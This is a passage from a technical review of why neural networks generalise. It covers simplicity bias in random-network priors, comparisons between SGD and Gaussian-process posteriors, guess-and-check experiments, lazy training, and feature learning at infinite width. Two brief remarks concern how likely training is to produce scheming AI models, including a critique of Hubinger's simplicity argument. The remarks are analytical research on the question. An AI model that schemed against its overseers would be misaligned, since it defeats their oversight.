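In their seven-input experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured the complexity of the functions that random networks produced. They wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of bits and ran a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which splits a string into fewer "words" when the string repeats itself. All the high-probability functions had low complexity on this measure. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing their variance, had very little effect on the overall spread of probabilities.

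The result also held when the researchers measured complexity without the compressor. A function was less probable when the smallest Boolean expression they found for it was larger, and when flipping one or two input bits changed its output more often. In a larger test, they labelled 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset with a four-layer convolutional network at 250 random weight settings. No labelling of that many images would turn up twice, so they estimated each labelling's probability from the corresponding Gaussian process. Labellings were less probable when more of the images had a differently labelled point nearby.

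They tested the Gaussian process itself on ten images of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. They sampled ten million labellings from random networks and ten million from the Gaussian process, and the frequencies of the labellings matched very closely. This is good evidence that networks of ordinary width are wide enough for the Gaussian process to approximate their prior at initialisation. But the test covered only ten images, which have 1,024 possible binary labellings, and the comparison included only labellings that appeared in both samples.

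The eigenvalues help to explain what kind of simplicity these networks favour. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, seven ±1 inputs, and weights and biases that both have variance 2, Yang and Salman calculate that the constant pattern alone accounts for more than 80% of the variance in the network's output. One function appeared in more than 10% of the 10,000 finite networks they sampled. Much of the bias is therefore a preference for giving nearly every input the same label.

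### Why likely functions are simple

A coding argument explains why complex functions cannot be common. Somebody who knows the architecture and the weight distribution could in principle calculate P(f) for every function and give the most probable functions the shortest codes. A standard code uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f, so a function that one random network in a thousand computes needs only about 10 bits on top of a description of the network. Let C(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Then

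C(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, or equivalently P(f) ≤ 2^(c − C(f)),

where c covers the description of the network and the code. The argument works for any map with a short description, and neural networks are only one case. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a usable version, P ≤ 2^(−aC̃ − b). Here C̃ is an estimate such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output.

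Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that the bound shows only that any bias networks have must be towards simplicity, not that they have one. A uniform prior also satisfies the bound. On seven binary inputs, it gives every function a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and no function needs much more than 128 bits to describe, because listing its 128 outputs is enough. The bound also depends only weakly on the network, so it is of little use for understanding how architectures differ.

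### Why simple functions need not be likely

The bound shows that every function with high prior probability is simple, but not that every simple function has high prior probability. Leonid Levin proved both statements for a universal computer running on random bits, in the theorem that inspired the bound. The second holds there because the shortest program for f has C(f) bits, so random bits reproduce that program with probability 2^(−C(f)), and f is at least that likely. Random weights are not a program for a universal computer, so this half of the proof fails for networks. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that under the practical bound many outputs have probabilities far below 2^(−C).

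The ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases provides a clean example, because it cannot compute the parity of three ±1 coordinates at any width. For a ReLU, φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, so

f(x) − f(−x) = √(2/n) × Σⱼ vⱼ (wⱼ·x),

which is linear in x. Flipping all three coordinates reverses parity, so a network that computed it would need f(x) − f(−x) to be positive at every input with parity +1. Those inputs are (1,1,1), (1,−1,−1), (−1,1,−1) and (−1,−1,1), and they add up to zero. The values of a linear function at these points must also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Parity therefore has a prior probability of exactly zero here, despite its short program. Adding biases or a second hidden layer removes the obstacle.

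The missing lower bound matters because it would guarantee that a learner makes few mistakes on simple targets. Suppose a Bayesian learner predicts the labels of a target function f one at a time. The product of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels equals the total prior probability of all the functions that agree with f so far, which is at least P(f), the prior probability of f itself. Every mistake, meaning a correct label that got a probability of one half or less, at least halves this product, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/P(f)) mistakes. If every function had a prior probability of at least 2^(−C(f) − c), the learner would make at most 50 + c mistakes on a function with a 50-bit program, however many inputs there were. The upper bound alone doesn't give this guarantee, so a prior that satisfies only the upper bound is not a full simplicity prior.

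Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that this floor under the probabilities, called universal dominance, is what makes Solomonoff's method reliable, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds. Sterkenburg also presents a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which shows that no computable prior can have such a floor for all computable targets. The argument applies to the infinite-width priors. Because the kernel formula is short, a short program can go through a list of inputs in order and give each one the label that is less likely under the Gaussian process, given the labels so far. Yet after t inputs the resulting labels have a prior probability of at most about 2⁻ᵗ, no higher than under a uniform prior.

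That function is contrived, and nobody would need to learn it. How many ordinary simple functions fall far below the bound is an empirical question, and the evidence comes mostly from maps other than neural networks. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines cases such as RNA structures and time series, and argues that researchers should expect simple outputs far below the bound by default. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs have little total probability. If the same holds for networks, a typical random network computes a function near the bound, and simple functions far below it need unusually regular weights. This is hard to test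 by sampling, which finds only the most common functions.

Hubinger's simplicity argument is that schemers are likely because their goals can be simple. The bound does not support this inference, which relies on the missing statement.

There is also disagreement about whether to compare network priors with Solomonoff's at all. Mingard and colleagues (2025) use Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and draw a qualitative parallel with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison is useful or even meaningful. Any prior P defines a code that uses log₂(1/P(f)) bits for a function f, and it favours functions that are short in that code, so every prior has some kind of simplicity bias. The experiments also show that the networks' code roughly agrees with several familiar measures of complexity. This is a substantive finding, but it describes one particular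 inductive bias, which will suit some problems and not others.

### How depth changes the prior

The four-input example shows what extra layers do. Each further ReLU layer applies k₁ to every correlation, which brings all the inputs closer together.

| Hidden layers | Constant | Each single coordinate | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.637 | 1.000 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 2.306 | 0.682 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 2.703 | 0.506 | 0.284 |

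As depth increases, the constant pattern's share of the total variance rises from 41% to 68%, and the ratio of parity's eigenvalue to that of the single coordinates rises from 36% to 56%. Depth therefore makes random networks more nearly constant, but weakens the bias towards simple patterns in the remaining variation.

Mingard and colleagues (2019) prove the first effect in general. They measure simplicity by entropy, which is low when a function gives most inputs the same label. For infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases, adding a layer never raises the average entropy on any set of inputs, and lowers it unless all the inputs were already perfectly correlated. As the number of layers goes to infinity, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches one half.

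Even a network with no hidden layers favours low entropy. For a single unit without a bias whose input is n bits, each 0 or 1, the same paper proves that the number of inputs labelled 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With seven bits, the function that is always 0 has a probability of 1/128, while the seven functions that label exactly one input 1 have a combined probability of 1/128. The proof first draws the sizes of the weights and then their signs, and shows that each of the 2ⁿ choices of signs gives a different count. The result depends on coding the bits as 0 and 1. If they are coded as 1 and −1, opposite inputs always get opposite labels, so exactly half of all inputs are labelled 1.

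Yang and Salman document the second effect for 128 coordinates and up to 128 layers. Each degree's share of the variance peaks at some depth and then falls, and this depth is greater for higher degrees. They also find that the NTK usually gives high degrees a larger share than the NNGP kernel does, as in the four-input example. In the finite networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied, complex functions became more common as the number of hidden layers rose from zero to two, probably because the perceptron with no hidden layer cannot express most functions. From two layers to eight, the distribution moved towards simpler functions.

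### How activation and weight variance change it

The preference for constant functions disappears if the network has no biases and its nonlinearity is odd, such as tanh or the similarly S-shaped erf. Negating the input then negates the output, so the constant labelling, which is the simplest and the most probable under the ReLU prior, becomes impossible. On the four inputs, each single coordinate has an eigenvalue of 2, while the constant pattern and parity have eigenvalues of 0.

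Large weights weaken the bias further. In a deep erf network without biases, each layer shrinks the correlation between two inputs unless they are identical or opposite. After enough layers, the outputs at all other pairs are almost independent. Yang and Salman show that with 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the non-zero eigenvalues on seven ±1 inputs are equal, so the prior is uniform over the functions whose output changes sign when the input does. Even in finite erf networks with two hidden layers and the same weight variance, none of the 10,000 functions they sampled appeared twice. A weak theorem still guarantees that, for every fully connected network, a higher degree never has a larger eigenvalue than a lower one if both are even or both are odd.

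ReLU networks are much less sensitive to the size of the weights. In a network without biases, doubling every weight rescales the output but doesn't change its sign, so the labels stay the same. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Teney and colleagues, who found that random networks cluster around a characteristic complexity, often but not always a low one.

Mingard and colleagues (2025) used tanh networks with ten layers of width 40 and seven binary inputs to study how strong a bias toward simple functions must be to offset the greater number of complex ones. With a weight standard deviation of 1, the probability of a function roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity, while the number of functions doubles. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, they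 estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but random networks almost always compute complex functions because there are so many more of them.

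## The view that the prior at initialisation largely decides what is learned

Ard Louis, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and their colleagues at Oxford hold that trained networks generalise mainly because of their prior. They argue that SGD finds each function that fits the data with a probability roughly proportional to that function's share of weight space. On this view, the optimiser brings the training error to zero but has little effect on which zero-error function the network computes.

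Mingard and colleagues separate two questions: why a network with far more parameters than data points generalises at all, and how to make a network that already generalises do somewhat better. They offer the prior as the answer to the first, and accept that batch size, learning rate and choice of optimiser matter for the second. They also point out that plain gradient descent, which has no random batches, generalises about as well as SGD on the scale relevant to the first question. The noise in SGD therefore can't be the main reason that networks generalise.

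### Why training would follow the prior

SGD moves downhill from a starting point, which is very different from drawing weights at random until a network fits. The argument that the two should give similar results is that a function with an enormous volume in weight space will usually also have an enormous basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it.

If f has 10²⁰ times the volume of g, and some bias in the optimiser multiplies g's relative chances by a thousand, SGD is still 10¹⁷ times more likely to find f. If f had only ten times the volume, the same bias would make g more likely. So the argument works only if the prior varies over many orders of magnitude, as it does for ordinary ReLU networks. Mingard and colleagues compare this to the finding that evolution tends to produce the RNA structures encoded by the largest number of gene sequences. The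 argument is only heuristic, because it sets no limit on how strongly an optimiser could distort the odds.

The prior also bears directly on test error. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, use a theorem from 1998. If f fits m randomly drawn training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

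A function with a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that fits 10,000 examples therefore has an error rate of at most 2.3%, with 99% confidence. The theorem holds however the network arrived at the function, so the prior can explain generalisation even if SGD is not an exact sampler, as long as SGD ends at functions whose prior probability is not too small.

In experiments on two image datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that log P(f) predicted test error more reliably than flatness, a popular rival explanation. Flatness measures how slowly the training error rises as the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can change the flatness by any amount without changing the function or its prior probability.

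### A million training runs

To test this view, Mingard and colleagues estimated both the probability that SGD finds a given function and that function's Bayesian posterior probability. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as even or odd. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, each time from a different random start, and stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They treated networks that gave the same labels to 100 test images as the same function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

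The researchers estimated the posterior with the corresponding NNGP, because drawing random weights until a network labelled 10,000 images correctly was infeasible. They treated the training labels as numerical targets of +1 and −1, drew a million samples of the outputs at the test images, and kept only their signs.

The trained networks got 1.88% of the test labels wrong on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%. For both SGD and the Gaussian process, the same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability. The two probabilities of each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. By comparison, only about one in 10²⁵ possible labellings has three errors or fewer.

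The researchers found similar correlations for convolutional networks on photographs of clothing, for an LSTM (a network that reads text) on film reviews, and for a small dataset of ionosphere measurements. Four variants of SGD also gave similar results. Many of these experiments used cross-entropy, for which the posterior has no exact formula, so the researchers had to approximate it. The match was looser in those experiments, and they think the approximation may be the reason.

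The agreement on 913 functions is less detailed than it might seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the chance of getting two particular images wrong was close to the product of the separate chances. The probabilities of all 913 functions therefore follow largely from 100 numbers, one error rate for each image. The experiment mainly established that SGD misclassifies each image about as often as the Gaussian process does.

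### Where the two probabilities came apart

The match was much worse with 20% of the training labels randomised. The trained networks got 13.4% of the test labels wrong, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The argument about basins predicts this, because with noisy labels no small group of functions dominates the posterior. It also means that the two agree closely only when the prior already strongly favours the true pattern in the data.

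The NTK did worse than the NNGP at predicting which functions SGD would find. Its average error, 1.69%, was similar, but functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs never appeared in ten million NTK samples. This is odd, since the NTK is the kernel meant to describe gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues suggest the cause may be the infinitesimal learning rate NTK theory assumes.

Training settings also had a measurable effect. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the second figure to 2.14%. These differences are tiny compared with the 50% error of random guessing, so they matter little for explaining why networks generalise at all. But the larger batches more than doubled the number of mistakes, which matters to somebody who needs to know which mistakes a network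 will make.

### Guessing the weights

On very small problems, researchers can sample weights at random directly, a method known as guess-and-check. Chiang and colleagues used it to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well fill more of weight space than those that don't. They reported that guessed networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the way Chiang and colleagues had set up SGD. They used 16 training images to teach networks to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart. With Chiang's initial weights, which were uniform between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check 82.8%. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the training loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images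 correctly, and SGD practically stops. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling the layers of these ReLU networks doesn't change the labels they predict. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all the training data, test accuracy improved in almost every case.

Part of the conflict with the Oxford results probably comes from different criteria for fitting the training data. Guess-and-check requires only the right labels, whereas the Gaussian process in the main MNIST experiment had targets of +1 and −1, which keep its outputs on the training images well away from zero. In the earlier example with two training points, this difference alone changed the prediction considerably. SGD also tends to push outputs away from zero, and Peleg and Hein found that trained networks kept a larger margin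 between the images and the decision boundary than guessed ones did. The closest match that Mingard and colleagues found was therefore between SGD and a sampler that already favoured clear margins, which gives less support to the simpler claim that SGD selects functions by their share of all the weights that classify the training data correctly.

The amount of data may explain more of it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* covers training sets too large for guessing, using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The method takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The higher the estimate for a combination, the less readily the walk moves there, so it visits rare combinations as often as common ones. The result shows which test accuracy is most common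 among the networks that fit every training image. For the smallest network, on all ten MNIST digits, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap between random sampling and SGD falls from 27 percentage points to 7, and most of the other networks and datasets in the study show the same trend. This trend would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often generalise as well as those trained by SGD, or better. But some narrowing is inevitable as both accuracies approach 100%. In relative terms, random sampling makes 1.6 times as many mistakes as SGD with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. It makes 1.7 times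 as many mistakes as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

If generalisation comes from the architecture rather than the optimiser, changing the architecture should affect guessed and trained networks alike. Peleg and Hein found this for depth, since extra layers made guessed networks generalise worse and had the same effect or none on trained ones. But widening a network improved the results of SGD and made almost no difference to guess-and-check, so that benefit must come from the optimiser. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that in a simple setting guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. They believe this is the first proof that guess-and-check can be inferior to gradient descent. In the study of binary weights, by contrast, random sampling usually did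 better in wider networks. The direction of these effects differs across the three studies, so it seems to depend on the network and task.

### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Neither method can be used on larger networks. Scherlis and Belrose, of EleutherAI, instead estimate the volume around a single trained network. They move its weights in a random direction until its outputs have changed by more than a set amount, record the distance, and repeat this in many directions to estimate the volume. Most of the volume lies in directions that random choice almost never hits, so the simple version of this method usually underestimates it by millions of orders of magnitude. Sampling the flatter directions more often improves the estimate, but Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate it then is.

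This uncertainty applies to the tiny probability they give for the language model Pythia 31M. The Oxford view depends only on how the volumes of rival solutions compare, so that probability is not evidence against it. To make that comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image network with 3.4 million parameters. They trained the first normally and the second to also do badly on a set of held-out images, so the second fitted the training data but generalised worse. The second had the smaller volume, as the Oxford view predicts. But the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would reach either solution.

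A less encouraging follow-up post from EleutherAI describes networks that learned modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. Networks with ReLU units and networks with a smoother nonlinearity called GELU had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks generalised after memorising the training data. Volume was a poor predictor of learning in general. The post concludes that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias.

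### Changing the prior

Researchers can also change the prior and see whether generalisation changes with it. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), a doctoral thesis that brings together much of the Oxford group's work, describes this test for tanh networks on Boolean data. Larger initial weights weaken the networks' preference for simple functions and also make them generalise poorly. This supports the view, although larger initial weights also change how training proceeds.

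On MNIST, the same kind of change revealed a difference between training and sampling. With a weight standard deviation of 5, individual samples from the Gaussian process got 41.0% of the test labels wrong, but trained networks got only 9.8% wrong. Mingard explains that the trained networks were close to the posterior mean instead of a random draw from the posterior. Averaging cancels much of the variation between samples, and the posterior mean has an error of about 10%. In this case the prior predicts the trained network well, even though SGD is not sampling from the posterior.

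The thesis also describes a network with discrete weights that is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each such network corresponds to a logical formula made of "and" clauses joined by "or", such as "(x₁ and not x₂) or x₃". The prior probability of a function falls exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. A Bayesian learner with this prior generally does well on functions with short formulas. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, moves the solutions towards small weights, where little of the prior probability lies. This shortens the formulas further and significantly improves generalisation on some simple functions, including a form of parity. So even in the group's own toy model, the prior is only part of the inductive bias, and weight decay adds to it.

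### What features are for

Unlike real networks, infinitely wide networks in the NNGP and NTK limits learn no features. Mingard has argued that this difference matters less than it seems, because features let a network be small but don't in themselves improve its inductive bias.

The argument is a thought experiment about a network so thin that it can only just represent the target function. If the early layers keep random weights and only the last layer is trained, the network will fail to learn the target, because the random layers will not produce the right features. The same procedure works if the layers are very wide, since enough of the random units will happen to be useful. Thin networks therefore have to learn features, while very wide ones can fit the target without doing so. Practical image networks are thin in this sense. An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours has about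 200,000 input values, and the layers of a typical network are at least a hundred times narrower. Mingard called the conclusion a conjecture, which would need a rigorous comparison of trained and randomly sampled networks of the same finite width.

A researcher who writes as interstice replied that there are three ways to make the thin network fit. One can widen it until training the last layer is enough, keep it thin and redraw all the weights until they work, or keep it thin and use SGD. All three methods fit the training data, but there is no reason to expect them to agree on new inputs. For example, SGD might develop a unit that detects cars. A wide network with fixed features has to approximate that unit with a huge weighted sum of random functions, which could match it on the training images and fail elsewhere. interstice admitted that this last part was also somewhat conjectural. Even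 so, the reply identifies a real gap in the argument, because we can't infer from a method's ability to fit a function which of the fitting functions it will produce.

Mingard's thesis later quantified the thin-network case. In a five-layer convolutional network for MNIST with all but the last layer frozen at random values, the final hidden layer needed about 1,000 units to fit the training data, at which point test accuracy was 95%. With every layer trained, 20 units were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on both training and test images. This confirms that learned features allow compression. But training every layer also improved test accuracy at a width of 1,000, where the frozen network already had enough features to fit the data. Mingard concludes that feature learning clearly helped generalisation here, which contradicts the other half of the original claim.

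The thesis also revisits the 2020 comparison, using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. The trained networks and the Gaussian process differed by 1.4 percentage points in overall accuracy, but they made their mistakes on different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the test images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks did so about 5% of the time. Mingard interprets this as a sign of feature learning and writes that the prior "is not sufficient to understand generalisation". Some of the difference could instead come from width, since the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network and the trained networks had finite width.

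*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), which Mingard co-wrote, makes the more modest argument that the usual measures of feature learning record how much a network's representations change, not whether the change improves generalisation.

### How far the evidence reaches

The 2020 experiments had to be small. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so a million runs would become a trillion. The researchers also chose tasks on which the networks make few errors, where the same functions come up often enough to count, and they expected the optimiser to matter more on harder tasks. They made the layers wide so that the Gaussian process would be a good approximation. Mingard's thesis adds that the match requires the weights in all but the last layer to stay close to their initial values. All of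 these choices favour agreement between SGD and the prior.

*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a summary for readers interested in AI safety, cautions that the results may not carry over to larger networks and problems. A comparable experiment on a frontier language model would take at least thousands of complete training runs. The largest network in any of these studies is Pythia 31M, for which the evidence is an estimate of the volume around one trained copy, not a count of what repeated training produces. The function counts also cover only the test set, so two networks that agree on all 100 test images count as the same function, no matter how differently they would behave on other inputs.

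## The view that fixed kernels fail because they learn no features

Critics of the infinite-width theories mostly accept the theorems but object that useful networks don't train the way the theorems describe. During training, some hidden units in an image network come to respond to curves or to cats, and some in a language model come to respond to elements of grammar. In the NNGP and NTK limits, hidden units keep computing the random functions they started with. In 2021, interstice, who also disputed Mingard's thought experiment about thin networks, argued that the two limits are a decent approximation on simple tasks but will break down on harder ones. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call the lack of features a "fatal weakness" of NTK theory as a model of practical networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), including Arthur Jacot, who introduced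 the NTK, conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the NTK limit is probably the wrong infinite-width limit to study.

### Counting how far each unit moves

The cause is a matter of scale. Take the network with one hidden layer again and leave out the constant 2:

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x).

Before training, the n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves an output of order 1.

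To raise the output, a gradient step raises the units with positive output weights and lowers those with negative ones. By the same calculation as for the weights earlier, each active unit moves by about vⱼ/√n and so adds about vⱼ²/n to the output. None of these contributions is negative, so they don't cancel. With n = 10,000, each unit moves by about 0.01, from a typical value of about 1, and the output moves by about 1.

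Replacing the factor 1/√n with 1/n makes the random terms add up to only about 1/√n, or 0.01 at the same width, so the network's initial output is close to zero. If every unit moves by d in the helpful direction, the output also moves by about d. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires each unit to move by about 1, which is as large as its starting value. The learning rate must also grow in proportion to n, because the gradients are smaller. Both networks have the same units and the same random starting weights, but only the one with the 1/n factor changes its hidden representation.

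Yang and Hu track this change with the feature kernel, the average product of the hidden units' values at two inputs. With the factor 1/√n, training changes the feature kernel by an amount that shrinks to zero as the network widens, whereas with 1/n the change stays of order 1.

### Why hidden layers stay the same in the two limits

The NNGP and the NTK both leave hidden representations as they were, but for different reasons.

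The NNGP posterior involves no training, only conditioning on the data. Pleiss and Cunningham, in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, explain why this conditioning doesn't affect the hidden layers. If the hidden weights of a finite network are fixed and the output weights are random, the outputs are Gaussian, with a kernel that depends on the hidden weights. In a narrow network this kernel varies from one random draw to the next, and fitting the data makes some kernels more probable than others, which is a Bayesian form of feature learning. In an infinitely wide network every draw gives the same kernel, so conditioning changes only the distribution of the output weights. Radford Neal, who discovered the Gaussian-process limit, called it "disappointing" for this reason.

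Pleiss and Cunningham show the effect with models that feed the output of one Gaussian process into another. A model with a single intermediate variable can fit a sudden step in the data, because it learns a low correlation between points on opposite sides of the step. As the number of intermediate variables grows, the kernel comes to depend only on the distance between inputs, and the fit gets worse. They found a similar effect in ordinary networks trained with a penalty on large weights. On small datasets, networks with 16 or fewer hidden units did best on test data. On CIFAR-10 the best width was about 500, and wider networks did worse. This pattern did not necessarily hold without the penalty.

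In NTK training, by contrast, the weights of every layer contribute to changes in the output. In the ReLU network with one hidden layer, after a small training step on an input, half of the change in the output at that input comes from the hidden weights, even though no hidden unit changes appreciably. Training the last layer alone would give the NNGP kernel, although people sometimes describe NTK training that way.

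### Laziness comes from the scale of the output

Since the factors 1/√n and 1/n give opposite results at the same width, width itself can't be what makes a network lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, who coined the term, show that almost any smooth model with adjustable parameters becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. A tiny movement of the parameters is then enough to fit the data, and over so short a distance the model hardly departs from its linear approximation. For squared error, training is lazy when the following number is much smaller than 1:

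(distance from the initial output to the target) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)².

Multiplying the model by α multiplies both kinds of derivative by α, so it divides this number by α if the initial distance stays about the same. For a hidden layer of n units whose sum is multiplied by s, Chizat and colleagues show that the number is at most of order 1/√n + 1/(ns). As the width grows, both terms go to zero if s = 1/√n, but the second term stays at 1 if s = 1/n.

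Suppose a network of width n computes f(x) = (α/n) × Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x). The NTK scaling sets α = √n, so α grows with the width and wide networks become lazy. Simon and colleagues illustrate this by repeating an experiment of Chizat's, training a "student" network of 200 ReLU units to reproduce a "teacher" with three. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew substantially and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. At this width, the NTK scaling sets α to about 14.

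A linear network is simple enough to show the effect of α exactly. Let φ be the identity, let the input be a single number, and train an infinitely wide network on one example with input 1 and target 1. Yang and Hu give formulas for the training of such a network, and when the steps are very small these have a short solution. Suppose a hidden unit starts with value u and output weight v. By the time the network fits the example, the unit's value is au + bv, where

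a² = (S + 1)/2, b² = (S − 1)/2, S = √(1 + 1/α²),

and the NTK has grown by a factor of S.

| Multiplier α | Final value of the hidden unit | NTK relative to its initial value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.35u + 2.13v | 10.05 |
| 1 | 1.10u + 0.46v | 1.41 |
| 30 | 1.00u + 0.02v | 1.0006 |

All three networks are infinitely wide and end up computing f(x) = x. The example shows how far the hidden units move, but with only one input coordinate, that movement can't affect generalisation.

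Learning no features does hurt performance on harder problems. Chizat and colleagues also trained a student network with 50 units on 1,000 examples with 100 input coordinates. They controlled laziness through the size of the initial weights, which has the same effect as changing the output scale α. Test error rose as the weights got larger, and levelled off at exactly the error of the linearised network. A rich network can turn its units towards useful directions, while a lazy one has to build its answer from the random directions its units start with. In 100 dimensions, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60° of any given direction.

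The same paper reports tests of image networks on CIFAR-10. A widened version of VGG-11, a standard network, classified 89.7% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7% when the researchers made it lazy. The gap is good evidence that ordinary training of such networks is not lazy, but it exaggerates the value of learned features. The lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, because its linearised problem was badly conditioned and gradient descent made slow progress. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84% on the test images.

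These results count against the strongest version of the Oxford view. Multiplying a network's output by a positive constant α doesn't change the sign of any output, so every value of α gives the same prior over labellings. α also cancels out of the formula for the mean of the NNGP posterior for exact targets. Yet α affects what gradient descent learns, so the prior at initialisation can't be the whole of a network's inductive bias. Peleg and Hein similarly found that smaller initial weights improved SGD but made no difference to random guessing.

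### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

In 2018 several groups worked out the infinite-width limit of a network with one hidden layer whose output is scaled by 1/n, where n is the number of hidden units. The output is then an average over the units, so the network can be described by the distribution of their input and output weights instead of unit by unit. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory. Training changes the distribution by an amount that doesn't shrink with width.

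Networks with several hidden layers are harder to scale. Yang and Hu calculate that in a network of width n with the standard parameterisation, which builds the factor 1/√n into the initial weights, one gradient step on the weights between two hidden layers changes the output by about n times the learning rate. At a width of 10,000, the learning rate can't be much above 0.0001 or the output will explode. At that rate, the units in the second layer move by only about 0.01, so the network is back in the lazy regime.

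Yang and Hu therefore studied a family of scalings in which each layer's weights and the learning rate can scale as any power of the width. They prove that if the output changes during training and no values grow without bound as the width increases, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. It fails for some linear networks.

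In one scaling from this family, the maximal update parameterisation, every layer changes as much as it can without making the network unstable. It differs from the standard parameterisation in the size of the output weights and in the learning rates. The table lists both, up to constant factors.

| Weights | Initial size, standard | Initial size, maximal update | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, maximal update |
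|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1/n | n |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

The smaller output weights keep the output from exploding, so the earlier layers can learn much faster. With one hidden layer, this scaling is equivalent to mean-field scaling.

Yang and Hu prove that in every infinite-width limit that allows feature learning, the network initially computes exactly zero on every input, whatever its random weights. Its output remains deterministic after any number of training steps, so every random start leads to the same function if the training examples and their order are the same. Yang and Hu point out that this is incompatible with a Bayesian reading. The odds of getting a schemer could not be a ratio of prior probabilities in such a limit, because the prior over functions puts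 all its probability on the zero function.

### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu tested their limit on two tasks that depend on learned features. The first was Word2Vec, an early method for learning an embedding, or list of numbers, for each word. A network with one hidden layer learns to predict a word from the words around it, and the hidden layer's values for a word become its embedding. Yang and Hu trained on two extracts from Wikipedia and tested the embeddings on analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman".

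| Network | Smaller extract | Larger extract |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| Width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| Infinite width, maximal update | 43.31% | 56.45% |
| Infinite width, NNGP or NTK | 0.0% | 0.0% |

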